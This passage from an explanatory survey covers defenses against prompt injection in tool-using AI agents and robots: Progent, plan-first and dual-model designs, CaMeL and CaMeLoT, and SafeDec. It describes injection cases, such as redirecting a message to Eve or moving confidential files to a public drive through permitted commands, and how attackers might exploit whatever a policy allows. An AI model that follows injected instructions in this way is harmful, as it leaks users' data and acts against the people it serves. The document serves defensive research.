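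Their system, Progent, checks finished calls against a policy that a model writes and keeps updating. A solver determines whether each update would permit any new call. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while those that add any need approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of updates needed approval. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed as useful as before.

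*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such policies by hand, and that Progent's automatic updates rely on a model to filter out malicious instructions. Human approval reduces that reliance, but the person must then tell Alice's request from the attacker's. Progent can also approve every addition automatically, in which case the approval step offers no protection.

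### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues want to make such judgments unnecessary. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

- An action selector picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
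- A plan-then-execute agent commits to a list of calls before it reads any outside data.
- In a map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as whether a file is an invoice.
- A dual-model design has one model that plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools.
- A code-then-execute agent writes its plan as a program, which can call tools and text-reading models.
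- Context minimization deletes the user's request before the model writes its final reply, which protects against instructions hidden in the request.

These designs restrict finished actions and the information a model receives. Decoder masks fit best into the map-reduce design, where they can limit each copy of the model to answering "yes" or "no". At most, a malicious file can then be misclassified as an invoice.

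Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the loss of usefulness case by case instead of measuring it. They expect little loss for an email assistant, because its sequence of actions rarely needs to depend on what it reads. A file assistant limited to hard-coded commands would lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors introduced in 2025, combines a planning model and a reading model with data-flow rules. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in restricted Python. To message Bob about a meeting, the program might read a chat channel, have the reading model extract Bob's address and pass it to the messaging tool. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with the people who may see it. Before running each tool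 call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. A prompt injection in the channel can make the reading model return Eve's address, but a policy can block any recipient that came from untrusted text. The same policy would block Bob's real address if it came from the channel.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as an agent without it. Nikolaou and colleagues' results suggest that it can still interfere with ordinary tasks. They ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, and it completed 49. Its policies blocked at least 17, and at least 22 more failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. An undefended agent might have failed at some of those too, but the comparison did not include one.

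CaMeL is also slow. On a subset of tasks, Li and colleagues measured a runtime overhead of 12.95 times for CaMeL and 1.63 times for their own ToolFence, which checks finished calls against permissions derived from the user's request. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the planning model's program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. This method covered 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. Most of the others depend on facts that are known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT can also enforce obligations, for example that a security agent must resolve or escalate every incident it opens. If a program fails the check, the planning model gets a description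 of the failing path and can repair the program.

### Robots and predicted consequences

A robot command such as "move forward" can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so its safety depends on what happens after it. *Constrained Decoding for Robot Foundation Models* describes SafeDec, which applies rules about a robot's position, such as staying inside an area or out of a forbidden zone, to the commands a model can output. To apply them, SafeDec needs a dynamics model, a function $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state $x_t$ and a possible action $a_t$. It masks every action whose predicted result would break a rule.

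In simulated homes, three robot models stayed in the permitted area in about 68% to 78% of runs without SafeDec. With SafeDec's hard masks, which make risky actions impossible, they obeyed in nearly all runs, but their task success fell by 5% to 10%. A softer version only makes risky actions less likely. With it, the models obeyed the rules in about 80% to 95% of runs, and their task success usually stayed within 1% to 3% of the original rate.

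The guarantee holds only if the predictions are right. Suppose a forbidden zone begins 0.55 meters ahead and the dynamics model predicts that one step forward covers 0.5 meters. The mask permits the step. If the floor is slippery and the robot slides 0.6 meters, it enters the zone. Developers can allow for such errors with a safety margin. Let $d(x, Z)$ be the distance from position $x$ to the zone $Z$. If the prediction is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then

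$$d\big(f(x_t, a_t), Z\big) > \varepsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad d(x_{t+1}, Z) > 0.$$

With a margin of 0.1 meters, the mask would have blocked the step. A larger margin tolerates larger errors but also keeps the robot out of more of the room. The mask must also predict far enough ahead. If a fast robot needs two meters to stop, a mask that predicts only half a meter ahead will reject the dangerous action too late for the robot to brake. When noise was added to the dynamics, SafeDec's compliance declined gradually.

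Software agents face the same problem when harm depends on the state of the world, for example when a payment might overdraw an account.

### Blocked attacks and permitted harm

Supporters say these limits exclude many attacks, and contrast them with defenses that try to recognize malicious text. In tests cited by Cardei and colleagues, most of those defenses failed against tailored attacks more than 90% of the time. Rewording an injection does not help against a fixed policy. Cardei and colleagues say that even an attacker who knew the policy could only steer the agent among the actions it allows.

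Critics reply that the permitted actions may be enough to cause harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who support such limits, describe a file assistant that commits in advance to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could make the assistant use these harmless-looking commands to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. The email to John about the fake invoice also uses only permitted calls.

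The benchmark results do not settle this dispute. AgentDojo fixes the attacker's goals in advance, and the automated attacker in the CoDA experiment could change only the wording of the injection. A success rate of zero therefore shows only that no attack reached any of the listed goals. An attacker who read the policy and looked for the most harmful action it permits might still succeed.

In a better test, attackers would know the policy and choose their own goals. Judges who did not know which defense was active would assess the damage from the final state of the accounts, files and mailboxes, including the contents of any outgoing messages. The same agent would face these attacks with no limits, with each kind of limit alone and with all four together. The people who would write the policies in practice should write them for the test, since expert-checked policies may make a system look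 safer than it would be in use. The test should also count the harmless tasks the agent completes and the times it has to ask a person for approval.

The supporters would be right that forbidden calls account for most of the danger if the limits reduced total damage almost as much as they reduced attackers' success on AgentDojo's fixed goals. The critics would be right if attackers did nearly as much damage through permitted calls. The answer probably depends on the tools. An attacker can do little harm through an agent that can only book one of three meeting rooms, but a great deal through one that writes to a manager who approves invoices.
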